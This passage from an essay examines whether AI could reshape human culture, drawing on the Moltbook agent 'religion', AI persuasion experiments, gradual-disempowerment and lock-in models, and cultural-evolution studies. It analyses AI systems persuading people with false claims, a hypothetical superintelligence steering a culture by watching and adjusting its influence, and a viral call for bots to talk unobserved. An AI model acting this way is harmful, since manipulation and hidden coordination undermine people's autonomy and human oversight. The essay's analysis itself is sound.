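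The models seem to add their own slant. Pollak and colleagues cite evidence that some of them drift towards spiritual themes when they talk to each other without human steering. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study of ideas that spread from one AI agent to another, found that talk of consciousness, resonance and mirrors kept turning up, largely regardless of what the idea was about. So when a user asks about the soul, the mirrors and spirals in the answer may come from the model. If thousands of users get similar answers, they may take the resemblance as confirmation that something real is speaking to them all.

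### The church of the lobster

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within two days an agent had announced the Church of Molt, whose followers call themselves Crustafarians. Its five tenets include "the congregation is the cache", and its scripture is called the Book of Molt. According to The Sunday Guardian, an agent called RenBot wrote the book, in which early AI programs lose their identity each time their memory resets and find salvation by shedding their shells.

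According to ForkLog, the founding agent's owner posted that the agent had "built a religion while i slept". Nobody has confirmed this, and even if it is true, it doesn't show that the agent acted independently. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that the owner of a Moltbook agent writes files that set its beliefs, personality and posting habits. Some owners leave the agent a lot of freedom and others very little. An owner could write "you are a prophet" in the file before going to sleep.

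Some of the apparent agents on Moltbook were people. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported that the security firm Wiz had found about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.6 million registered agents. A Wiz researcher had his own agent register a million accounts and found that he could post as any agent on the site. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's report that people posing as bots wrote many of the viral comments. One of these was a call for spaces where bots could talk unobserved, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had shared, according to Business Today (2026).

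Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of agents' posts to try to separate human influence from autonomous activity. Most agents ran on software that activated them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person was prompting them. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. For example, gaps of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 hours give a ratio of about 0.1, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5 and 11 hours have the same average but give a ratio above 1. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

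By this measure, 15.3% of the agents with enough posts to classify were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. The account that first posted about Crustafarianism was one of the irregular ones. After a security breach took the site offline for 44 hours, the religion's share of posts fell from 0.51% to 0.18%.

The evidence is indirect, because the timing of an agent's posts doesn't show who thought of the words. An agent that preaches every four hours on its owner's orders would count as autonomous. Li's main check on the method was the order in which agents came back after the shutdown, but the paper gives two conflicting accounts of that order. In one, the human-influenced agents returned first because their owners had to log them in again. In the other, the autonomous agents returned before the owners did because they needed no such help. The fall in lobster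 posts could also be due to fading interest in the joke.

*Let There Be Claws* (2026) found sermons, testimonials and doctrinal disputes on Moltbook within days, but does not settle whether they came from prompts, the agents' interaction, or both. Agents could easily have produced them without any plan. The business professor Ethan Mollick told Huamani that models know both Reddit and science fiction well, so an agent told to post on a site like this will write something that looks like a Reddit comment with AI clichés.

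The religion doesn't seem to have caught on among the agents. By Li's count, only about one post in 200 was about it even before the shutdown. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found no lasting shared references or influential figures on the site, although it assumes that no humans took part.

Astral Codex Ten proposes a good test for telling a religion from a performance. If agents adopt a rule against using their software tools on the Sabbath, the test is whether they stop using them even when their owners have work for them. None of these accounts describes an agent that changed how it worked because of the Claw, or a person who took up the faith.

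But people did believe that machines on Moltbook had spontaneously become conscious and founded a religion. Elon Musk called the site the "very early stages of the singularity", and Li mentions a cryptocurrency that rose 1,800% on the idea that machines had become sentient. People mostly heard this story from other people, who offered screenshots as evidence. It affected what they did with their money, a larger effect than the Book of Molt had.

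### From one conversation to a shared belief

Pollak and Morrin, who are psychiatry researchers at King's College London, and Shanahan think that something broader lies behind such episodes. They call it philosophical vertigo, a loosening of the criteria people normally use to decide what is real and what things mean. It has three components:

- **Ontological shock** is a rapid change in what kinds of thing a person thinks exist, such as minds without bodies.
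- **Epistemic destabilisation** is a loss of agreement about whom to trust and what counts as evidence.
- **Affective saturation** is the feeling that everything is urgent and full of meaning because some enormous change is about to happen.

Pollak and colleagues describe two ways people come to hold such beliefs. On the public pathway, a family that never uses a chatbot still hears about faked voices, sees advertisements for household companions, and reads headlines that resemble science fiction. On the private pathway, a person's own conversations with a chatbot change how she forms beliefs. If an assistant is warm and remembers her, she may come to trust it more than its evidence warrants. The pathways can reinforce each other, since someone who has read serious people debating whether AI is conscious may more easily believe a chatbot that says it is.

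They also suggest how a private belief could spread:

1. A person and a chatbot work out a new view of the world together.
2. The person writes about it at length, with the chatbot's help, and publishes the result.
3. People who have had similar conversations recognise the themes, share the most exciting versions, and form a community.
4. Developers train later models on text that includes these writings.
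5. The later models bring up the same themes more readily with new users.

The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann has described how charismatic Christians practise for months before God's voice stops sounding like their own thoughts. At first, they have to imagine both sides of the conversation. A chatbot supplies the other side immediately, and a lone user has no pastor or fellow believer to notice if something is going wrong.

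The spiral communities illustrate the first three steps, but there is less evidence for the last two. Pollak and colleagues give the example of an eye disease that academics made up in 2024 and described in two obviously bogus papers. Chatbots later told people who asked for medical information that the disease was real. This shows that a small amount of text can influence what chatbots say, although a chatbot that searches the web could have found the papers without being trained on them. To show that spiral writings have made later models more mystical, researchers would need to compare models trained with and without those writings.

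### Rare delusions and a wider hypothesis

In a small number of cases, people have developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Psychiatrists have described grandiose and paranoid beliefs, often about a conscious or all-knowing AI, that a chatbot confirmed, elaborated or suggested. Some of these people had no recorded history of severe mental illness. The consequences have included isolation, hospital admission, suicide and homicide. Pollak and colleagues give no figure for how common this is.

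They call these cases "sentinel events", by analogy with the few severe illnesses that alert doctors to an outbreak. On this view, the same process affects many more people mildly. It doesn't make them ill, but it leaves them more willing to believe strange claims or see hidden meaning in coincidences.

This wider process is a hypothesis, and the paper contains no new data to support it. The severe cases could instead have other causes, such as mania or lack of sleep, and tell us little about other users. A study that followed a large, ordinary group of users could help test the hypothesis. If it is right, mild changes should be common and increase with certain kinds of conversation, and cases should range gradually from mild to severe. Two of the paper's authors have had research funding from OpenAI and the third works for Google's parent company, so replication by people without such ties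 would be welcome.

Whether a belief counts as a delusion or a religion also depends partly on how many people share it. In the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, a delusion is a belief that others do not share and that falls outside what the person's culture accepts. Pollak and colleagues cite polls in which about 10% of adults think AI is already conscious, so this belief alone can hardly be a symptom. They suggest paying more attention to how a belief affects someone's life. That seems right for a doctor, who needs to know whether the patient is sleeping and still seeing her friends, but it doesn't settle whether the belief is true.

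They also consider what might happen to shared belief. Each person could end up alone with an AI and a private standard of truth, or society could split into many small subcultures. More hopefully, a new framework might spread widely enough for laws and institutions to adapt to it. The first outcome would be bad, but a whole society would not be living by one AI-made myth.

### Staying open to correction

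Pollak and colleagues argue that explaining that chatbots are only machines won't be enough, because people respond socially to computers even when they know what they are. The researchers recommend what they call philosophical corrigibility. In AI safety research, a corrigible system lets its operators correct it, even when this conflicts with its current goals. A philosophically corrigible person holds beliefs firmly enough to act on them, but is clear about what would make her revise them. This is meant to keep people from either refusing to rethink anything or deciding that no view is better than any other. Pollak and colleagues want ordinary citizens to learn the skill, and they cite studies in which philosophy lessons improved children's critical thinking and short training exercises made people less susceptible to online falsehoods. These studies don't show that the skill would protect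 someone through months of conversation with a chatbot.

The analogy is incomplete because a corrigible AI has known operators, whereas a person has to decide whose corrections to accept. Ana was open to correction, and her assistant corrected her in the evenings for three years. Being clear in advance might have helped her more. If she had decided at the start that only her father's wishes or her own illness could justify a nursing home, she could have checked her new standard against that decision.

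### Are people the real authors?

Shanahan prompted an AI system to write the Xeno Sutra, chose one of four versions and helped write the commentary. Human owners wrote the files behind Moltbook's AI prophets, and the Flamebearers decide what to publish. These cases could suggest that the few myths made with AI so far were made by people using it as a tool.

One reply, which draws on Shanahan and colleagues, is that human scripture also has many authors. Buddhists attribute the sutras to the Buddha, but many date from long after his time, and communities collected and reshaped them. Tibetan tradition also accepts "treasure" texts that chosen individuals discover or receive in visions. It holds that the scholar Asanga received five treatises from Maitreya, the future Buddha that Shanahan asked ChatGPT to meet. If selection and interpretation by others ruled out authorship, they would also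 rule it out for whoever first composed the sayings in a sutra.

The reply is effective against the idea that only a sole author counts, but it doesn't make the cases equal. Generations of Buddhists tried to live by their texts and kept copying the ones they valued, while Shanahan picked one of four. The people who composed the older texts also had bodies, parents and a fear of death, which gives a reader some idea of what they meant.

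Premise 3 requires only that AI's contribution make a difference, not that AI be the sole author. The sutra's wording meets that standard, since most of the phrases Shanahan and colleagues searched for appeared nowhere else, but its themes came largely from Shanahan. Similarly, in Chen's tangram groups with eight agents, the agents influenced the words more than the ideas.

After reciting the sutra, ChatGPT also helped interpret it by writing two short commentaries in the voices of long-dead Zen masters. People still mostly choose which stories to keep, but a company could automate that too by showing different versions of a story to millions of users and keeping whichever one brought the most people back.

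## How could a superintelligence shape a whole culture?

Changing what a whole society values would be harder than testing stories on users, where a company only has to count how many come back. An AI system trying to steer a culture would need to persuade people, predict how they would react to it and to each other, reach enough of them, and keep going until the change lasted. Premise 3, that a superintelligent system could be the most influential participant of all, requires either that the system could do all this or that the culture would drift under its influence without any such effort.

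### How persuasive is AI already?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; also published in *Science*) reports the largest experiments on persuasion by chatbots. Almost 77,000 UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds, and rated it again. When the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible, opinions moved about 8.3 points more than in a comparison group that had no such conversation.

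Knowing about a person made AI only slightly more persuasive in a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, although many people worry about this kind of targeting. They gave some models the person's initial opinion rating and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age and party. This personalization added an average of 0.4 points to the shift in people's opinions, and no method of personalizing added more than one point. Appealing to people's moral values worked less well than a plain instruction to persuade. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, with an average shift of 10.6 points.

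Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. At that rate, a ten-point gain would require roughly two million times as much computing power. But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently at the final stage, so size alone is a poor guide to what a future system could do.

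Greater persuasiveness often came with lower accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the falsehoods don't seem to have been what changed people's minds, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then matched AI against skilled human persuaders, including the top performers from a persuasion tournament, canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers did not tell the people being persuaded whether their partner was human.

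| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

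Debaters took about a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

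People who talked to the AI also gave Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had chatted about a neutral topic. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years, increased donations by about 7 pence.

### How long does it last?

In September 2026 the researchers surveyed the same people again. After a typical gap of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

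An effect of 1.9 points is small, but people talk to assistants repeatedly. Ten conversations on the same subject could leave a lasting shift of 19 points if their lasting effects added up, but might leave only about two if each conversation just renewed the effect of the last. Hackenburg and colleagues call for experiments on repeated conversations, and the case for steering depends heavily on the results. It also depends on whether values, which probably change less easily than opinions about policies, would shift in the same way.

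### Are people too stubborn to steer?

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Mercier argues that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by preachers, politicians or advertisers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he reasoned that if people had usually lost out by listening to each other, they would have evolved to stop. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to where something is. Humans can safely pay attention because they check who is talking and whether the argument is any good.

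Mercier's own example of honest communication suggests how AI could get past these checks. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach, and the dogs can take this as a sign of fitness because a sick gazelle couldn't do it. Similarly, someone who could produce forty relevant facts about a policy on demand had usually studied it. A language model can produce forty claims whether or not they are true. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) also rejects the idea that people are gullible in general, but concludes that models can still talk them into conspiracy theories.

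Mercier also thinks people are right to ignore much of what they hear from strangers, partly because they can't argue back. People can argue with a chatbot, and in the 2025 experiments, a conversation with one was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message.

According to a passage quoted in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, Mercier believes that changing people's minds against their inclinations takes "long-established, carefully maintained trust, clearly demonstrated expertise, and sound arguments". The reviewer thinks this underestimates self-interested manipulation. Even if Mercier is right, an assistant that has spent three years giving someone good advice about her health, job and tax return could meet all three conditions. His argument applies better to a propagandist's unsolicited bot than to an assistant like Ana's.

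Stubbornness also varies with age. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that Germans who grew up under the Nazis were, half a century later, still more anti-Semitic than Germans born before or after them. A regime that has trouble converting adults may do better with their children, who have fewer settled views. An AI system that people consult from childhood would have the same advantage.

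### Can anyone predict what a culture will do?

To steer a culture, a system also has to know how its words will affect people. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a small version of this in 2025. They trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, they used it to choose the reply predicted to be most persuasive from at least 12 options. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points for openly released models, but only about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones.

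Predicting a whole society is a different problem, because people also copy each other. In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment called Music Lab. More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors could not see what others had downloaded. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight separate "worlds", where each visitor could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

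The eight worlds had the same songs and the same kind of listeners, but different hits. One song, "Lockdown", ranked 26th among the visitors who chose alone, first in one of the worlds, and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. Studying the songs or the listeners more closely wouldn't have helped much in predicting the hits, because the differences came from small accidents early on.

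This limits what even a superintelligent system could forecast, but the system could still steer a culture by watching what happens and adjusting its influence. In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts inverted a popularity chart so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Many songs kept some of their false popularity, although the very best ones recovered. Whoever controls the chart can see which songs catch on and intervene again. Similarly, an assistant with a billion users could introduce a new way of talking about daughters, watch whether people adopt it, and change its approach if they don't.

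### Reach and rivals

A persuasive system still needs an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that platforms can block unknown accounts, that the number of people who see a message usually matters more than how good it is, and that few people outside a paid survey will spend 14 minutes debating policy with a stranger. These limits apply most clearly to political campaigns. People bring their own problems to a personal assistant, and someone who would never discuss elder-care policy might talk to it for an hour about caring for her father.

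A superintelligent system might also have rivals. If two parties use equally persuasive AI on the same voters, their efforts should partly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues still see a danger, because the companies that supply both sides can decide which positions their models will argue for.

Competition also doesn't prevent changes that suit every competitor. Coca-Cola and Pepsi have competed for more than a century, and together they have made cola popular around the world. Rahman and colleagues found that models from three rival companies all nudged people's stated priorities towards ambition and away from tradition. If that slant is real, more rivals with the same slant would add to it. A culture may still change even if competition makes it harder for any one system to choose the direction.

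### Which limits could greater intelligence lift?

Some of the AI's present advantage can't grow much, because people can only read so fast. Adults read about 240 words a minute. In the 2026 experiments, the typical conversation had six AI replies of almost 300 words each, which would take more than seven of its 14 minutes to read. A faster system could hardly fit in many more claims, so a smarter system would have to choose better claims.

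That choice could be improved. Personalisation produced small gains using a few facts about each person, but an assistant may have years of someone's conversations. A more intelligent system might see from these which consideration would matter to that person, as a close friend sometimes can. It might also recognise when saying nothing would work better. Nobody has tested how much difference this would make, and there may be limits to how far anyone can persuade people.

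Intelligence could help a system respond sooner to the early accidents that decide which songs become hits, but it wouldn't remove them. It could extend the system's reach indirectly, by making the system so useful that people want it in every school and hospital. It would let one system defeat its rivals only if that system got far enough ahead of them. It wouldn't make a generation grow up faster.

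Deliberately steering a whole culture is possible, but the experiments are far from showing it. They show large short-term effects on opinions in conversations that people were paid to have. To do it, a superintelligent system would need effects that build up, an audience that stays for years, and either no equal rivals or rivals that push in the same direction.

### What if culture no longer needed people?

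Drift would require none of this planning. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, the state and culture through a series of small changes, even if no AI ever seized power. Their argument about culture goes like this:

1. Ideas, practices and values compete to spread. Some spread because they help people, as recipes and currencies do, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses.
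2. All of them have needed human hosts. An idea that ruined the community that held it tended to disappear with the community, which set a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become.
3. Printing presses and cameras changed how ideas travelled, but people still did the writing, choosing and reading. AI could take over all of this.
4. Ideas could then succeed because AI systems find them easy to understand and pass on, even if they do people no good.
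5. People would let this happen, because AI offers cheap entertainment and endless patience, and avoiding it gets harder once everyone else uses it.
6. Culture would also change faster, leaving people less time to learn which new ideas are dangerous.

The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, illustrate step 2. They had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and have only a handful today, because a community that has no children must keep finding converts. An AI system could keep promoting celibacy even if no Shakers were left.

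But a doctrine that only machines repeat harms nobody. The argument works only if people keep picking up ideas from AI, which would make them hosts again. An analogy with infectious disease could repair the argument. A deadly infection can die out in an isolated village, but if bats also carry it, it can return after every outbreak. Similarly, an idea that AI systems keep repeating could outlast the communities it damaged and spread to new ones.

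The old limit was also very loose. Foot-binding crippled Chinese girls for centuries without destroying the society that practised it, and it ended largely because reformers campaigned against it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the protection was imperfect and that people also guide culture deliberately through criticism and education. In the short run, these probably protect people more than the slow failure of harmful communities does. The loss of human hosts would therefore be most dangerous if people also stopped noticing that something was wrong, or could no longer act on it.

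In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, human culture thrives but has less influence. They compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while the surrounding society makes most of the decisions. In the more extreme outcome, culture changes too fast for people to follow and produces "meanings that humans can neither fully understand nor meaningfully engage with".

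It isn't obvious how anyone could live by such a meaning. A poem that no human can follow won't change how a daughter treats her father. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a possible answer by comparing future culture to the legal system, which most people can use only through a lawyer. People might have to take part in some areas of life through an AI intermediary and follow its advice without understanding what the advice was about. This would support premise 4, and it fits the earlier point that people can follow a simple rule without understanding the reasons for it. But it is a conjecture about the future, and the paper's evidence from existing systems is much more modest.

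Kulveit and colleagues' main example is "Sydney", a personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Sydney was moody, defensive about its identity, and sometimes hostile. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and later models learned from this text. Models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1, could then take on a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues see Sydney as an early piece of culture that survives partly because machines reproduce it so easily.

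The example supports step 4 only in part. Sydney first spread among people, who shared it because they found it funny or alarming. Companies now usually train their models not to behave that way, so people were still deciding which patterns survived. Sydney does suggest that a pattern nobody designed can pass from one company's model to another's through public writing, as Pollak and colleagues fear the spiral stories will.

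### How a feedback loop could lock beliefs in

Kulveit and colleagues call the effects of such loops largely mysterious. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model of one such loop, in which language models learn from people, people learn from the models, and developers train the next models on what people now say. They argue that this loop can make a whole population certain of something false.

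Suppose that 100 people and an AI are estimating what share of old people would rather stay at home than move to a nursing home. Each person keeps gathering a little evidence of her own and tells the AI her overall view. The AI combines all the views and reports the result, and each person combines this report with her own evidence. But the AI's report already includes her view, and her view already includes the AI's previous report. Because each treats the other as an independent source, they count the same evidence again in every round.

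How much damage this does depends on trust. Let *a* be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and *b* the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as her own. With *n* people, each round trip multiplies the recycled confidence by

*n* × *a* × *b*

If *a* and *b* are both 0.05, the product is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25. Recycled confidence shrinks to a quarter of its size on each trip, and new evidence eventually leads everyone to the right answer. If both are 0.2, the product is 4, and recycled confidence grows about a thousandfold in five trips. New evidence arrives only at a steady rate, so it can't offset this growth, and the group becomes ever more certain of conclusions based on early errors. Qiu and colleagues prove that when the product is above 1, the group's beliefs will almost surely not settle on the truth.

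With a billion users, very small weights would be enough for lock-in. But this depends on the AI adding up the confidence of all its users. If it averaged their confidence instead, giving all users together the weight of one person, *n* × *a* would be 1 and the product would be *b*. Lock-in would then happen only if people trusted the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues note that people discount each member of a large group more heavily, but they haven't measured the weights that real people or training methods use.

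They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano. The copies began with opinions from a Reddit forum on four subjects, including population decline, and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had access to all their opinions. On every subject, the copies' opinions converged near one end of the range. However, the authority was another copy of the same model, and the researchers had told the others how much to trust it.

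For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues analyzed about 838,000 conversations held over a year on a site that gave people access to OpenAI's models. They arranged the concepts in these conversations into a tree and picked out those related to morality, politics or religion. They counted a set of messages as diverse if two concepts drawn at random from it were usually on distant branches.

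The results were mixed. Over the year, the diversity of value-related concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version, as the hypothesis predicts. In an analysis that followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for other differences, all six measures fell after the updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

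Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops happened. A newer version might be more reluctant to discuss religion, for example, and users might stop asking about it without changing what they believe. Chatbot companies could run a better test by randomly giving some users a version that hadn't learned from recent conversations.

The model also assumes that there is a right answer. There is one about what old people want, but philosophers disagree about whether there is one about what a daughter owes her father. If Street is right, a population that settled on a single standard might not be mistaken. It would still have lost people like Vera, the last islander to put friendship first, who could have argued for a different standard.

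### Will institutions slow it down?

Some critics accept that AI will bring great changes but doubt that they will come quickly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a new species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving fast but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years.

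Similar checks slow change in much of culture. A school curriculum, a liturgy or the practice of a family court changes only when committees, clergy or judges change it. This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligent system could remake a society's institutions within a few years, however persuasive it was.

Institutional checks on AI are a weaker reason to expect values to stay the same. Ana's standard changed in private conversations, which no institution had to approve. The internet is a normal technology on this view, and it has still changed how people find partners and what they expect to keep private. Competition between organisations also weakens these checks, and Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations that resist AI to lose out to those that don't.

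Kapoor and colleagues would like some delays removed. They favor faster ways of testing drugs, for instance, along with reformed institutions and a society better able to withstand AI's risks. In culture, it is hard to tell useful delays from wasteful ones. A slow curriculum committee can keep a good textbook out of schools for years, but it can also give parents time to find out what is in a bad one.

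### Is superintelligence itself the story?

Other critics think people are already telling a dangerous story about AI. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024), a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the word "superhuman". She argues that current AI has no feelings or experience of the world, so calling it superhuman implies that these are not an important part of being human. She notes that OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as outperforming people at "most economically valuable work", which leaves out playing with one's children. When she tells audiences that ChatGPT only generates expected patterns of language, someone usually replies, in all seriousness, that people do the same.

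O'Sullivan (2025), a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that executives benefit from warning of godlike machines, because the warnings make them look indispensable and draw attention away from present harms, such as the algorithms that direct warehouse workers. O'Sullivan also argues that repeating the prediction helps make it come true, because money and talented researchers flow towards the future people expect. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, makes a similar complaint about President Trump's proposal, in a UN speech, to rename AI "super intelligence".

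These objections don't show that a superintelligent system couldn't shape a culture. A forecast can be right even if its authors profit from it. Vallor's point about feelings doesn't refute premise 3, which doesn't require the system to feel anything. O'Sullivan is right that distant risks can draw attention away from present ones, but some research helps with both. For example, an experiment on how chatbots change opinions is useful to people worried about next year's election and to people worried about superintelligence.

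Their argument still fits premises 1 and 2 very well as an account of how values change. Superintelligence is a shared story that investors, governments and frightened teenagers already use to explain what they do. If this story leads people to judge themselves by their output, it will have changed a value without any machine having to be intelligent. Vallor's evidence for this is mainly conversations with colleagues and audiences, so it is hard to say how far the change has gone.

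Vallor also thinks it could reverse. She borrows an example from the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who saw people return to cooking as a cherished craft after the microwave made it unnecessary. Something similar might happen with conversation or care. But people described themselves as machines long before they could talk to one. Ana's assistant called her evenings a load because it learned to talk that way from people, who had complained of burnout since the 1970s.

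## Have people ever understood the stories they live by?

Ana has probably never heard where the word "burnout" came from. The psychologist Herbert Freudenberger popularized it in the 1970s after working at a free clinic in New York, where people used it for the effects of heavy drug use. Millions have since used it to decide how much they can give to a job or a parent, and hardly any of them know its history. People have always lived by words, rules and stories that they didn't make and couldn't explain, so a critic can reasonably ask what a superintelligent system would change.

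Premise 5 is that it is bad to live by values one cannot interpret or contest. If the critic is right that hardly anyone has ever been able to interpret their values, then either nearly every human life has been bad in this way or the premise's standard is too high.

The answer depends on what people fail to understand. It could be any of four things about a framework:

- its origin, meaning who made it or how it arose
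- its effects, meaning what happens because people live by it
- its content, meaning what it requires, permits or claims
- its reasons, meaning the considerations that justify it, or that its makers thought justified it

A medieval villager could have a good idea of what Easter was about and still lack all four kinds of understanding. She celebrated Easter on the Sunday the priest announced and couldn't have calculated the date herself (content). She didn't know that bishops had argued about the date for centuries (origin), why they wanted every church to celebrate on the same day (reasons), or how much of the herring trade depended on the weeks of fasting beforehand (effects).

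### A poison that nobody knew about

Joseph Henrich, an American scholar of human evolution, gives the best-known example of a practice whose effects are hard to see. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints long extracts from his book *The Secret of Our Success*. Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root that feeds people in dry parts of the tropics, but some varieties release cyanide when eaten. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink and leave the starch and fibre to sit for two more days before baking them. The women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

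Henrich imagines a mother who wonders whether every step in preparing the roots is necessary. She tries just boiling them, which removes the bitter taste and prevents the vomiting and diarrhoea. She has more time for her children, and everyone seems well. Years later, her family develop swollen necks, nerve damage or paralysed legs, and she has no way of connecting these with the shortcut. Henrich calls the skipped steps causally opaque because a person can't easily work out what they do. He thinks the method developed over generations as people copied the healthier and more successful members of their communities, without knowing which habits made the difference.

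Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the Tukanoans are acting on faith. The laborious early steps remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness, which anyone can notice. They asked Darna Dufour, who had measured the cyanide at each stage, about the two-day wait. She replied that waiting gives the bread a sourdough taste and a better texture, and that people often commented on how well a woman made it. So a Tukanoan woman may have a good reason for every step, even if that reason isn't to protect her family from paralysis. Mercier and Morin accept that people may like sour bread only because they grew up with it, and suggest testing this by offering both kinds to people from other cultures.

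In another of Henrich's examples, a practice might stop working if people understood it. Naskapi hunters in Labrador heated a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Hunters tend to return to places where they have succeeded, and caribou learn to avoid those places, so the best strategy is to choose at random. The cracks were probably close to random. If the hunters had realised that the bone couldn't predict anything, they might have dropped the ritual and gone back to their hunches. Henrich says only that the ritual may have worked this way.

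### A faster wheel and no better idea why

In a 2019 laboratory experiment, the anthropologist Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether a device can improve while its users' understanding stays the same. They arranged French university students in 14 chains of five and gave them a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each spoke. Each student had five attempts to get the wheel down a one-metre track as quickly as possible. The next student in the chain saw the last two arrangements of the weights and how well each had performed. After their attempts, all the students took a ten-question test in which they predicted which of two wheels would be faster.

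On the first student's last attempt in each chain, the wheel averaged 123.6 metres an hour, covering the track in about 29 seconds. On the fifth student's last attempt, it averaged 145.7 metres an hour, or about 25 seconds, which closed roughly 70% of the gap between the first students' speed and the fastest possible. The average test score was 4.60 at the start of the chains and 4.47 at the end.

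In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person, and their wheels improved at about the same rate. A wheel's speed depends on how far the weights are from the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass lies. Of the 56 theories that students inherited, 32 covered only one of these factors, six covered both, and 18 were irrelevant. Students who inherited a theory about one factor did better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other, probably because they had stopped trying arrangements that the theory didn't mention. A story that explains a custom could affect the people who keep it in the same way.

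Olivier Morin says in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that imperfect understanding isn't the same as no understanding. The students avoided arrangements that would have made the wheel worse in both respects, so they weren't moving the weights blindly. Researchers still disagree about how much technology owes to reasoning about causes, according to *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*.

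For values, the experiment's more important limit is that the students could see how fast each wheel had gone. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* explains that a practice can improve without accurate understanding as long as people selectively copy the solutions that succeed. The students could tell which wheels to copy because everyone agrees that 25 seconds is better than 29. Ana's case has no such agreed measure, because people who disagree about what a daughter owes her father also disagree about what would count as doing better.

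People keep norms they can't explain. According to an article by the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, most people accept monogamous marriage but few can say why. But a norm's survival is weak evidence that it is good. Cultural evolution favours traditions that help people survive and reproduce, and these needn't be the more moral or truthful ones, as the University of Notre Dame page notes. The page also cites John Stuart Mill, who thought that someone who follows a tradition without knowing why holds "a dead dogma, not a living truth". On Mill's view, living like this is bad for people even though it is common.

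### Rules that nobody designed

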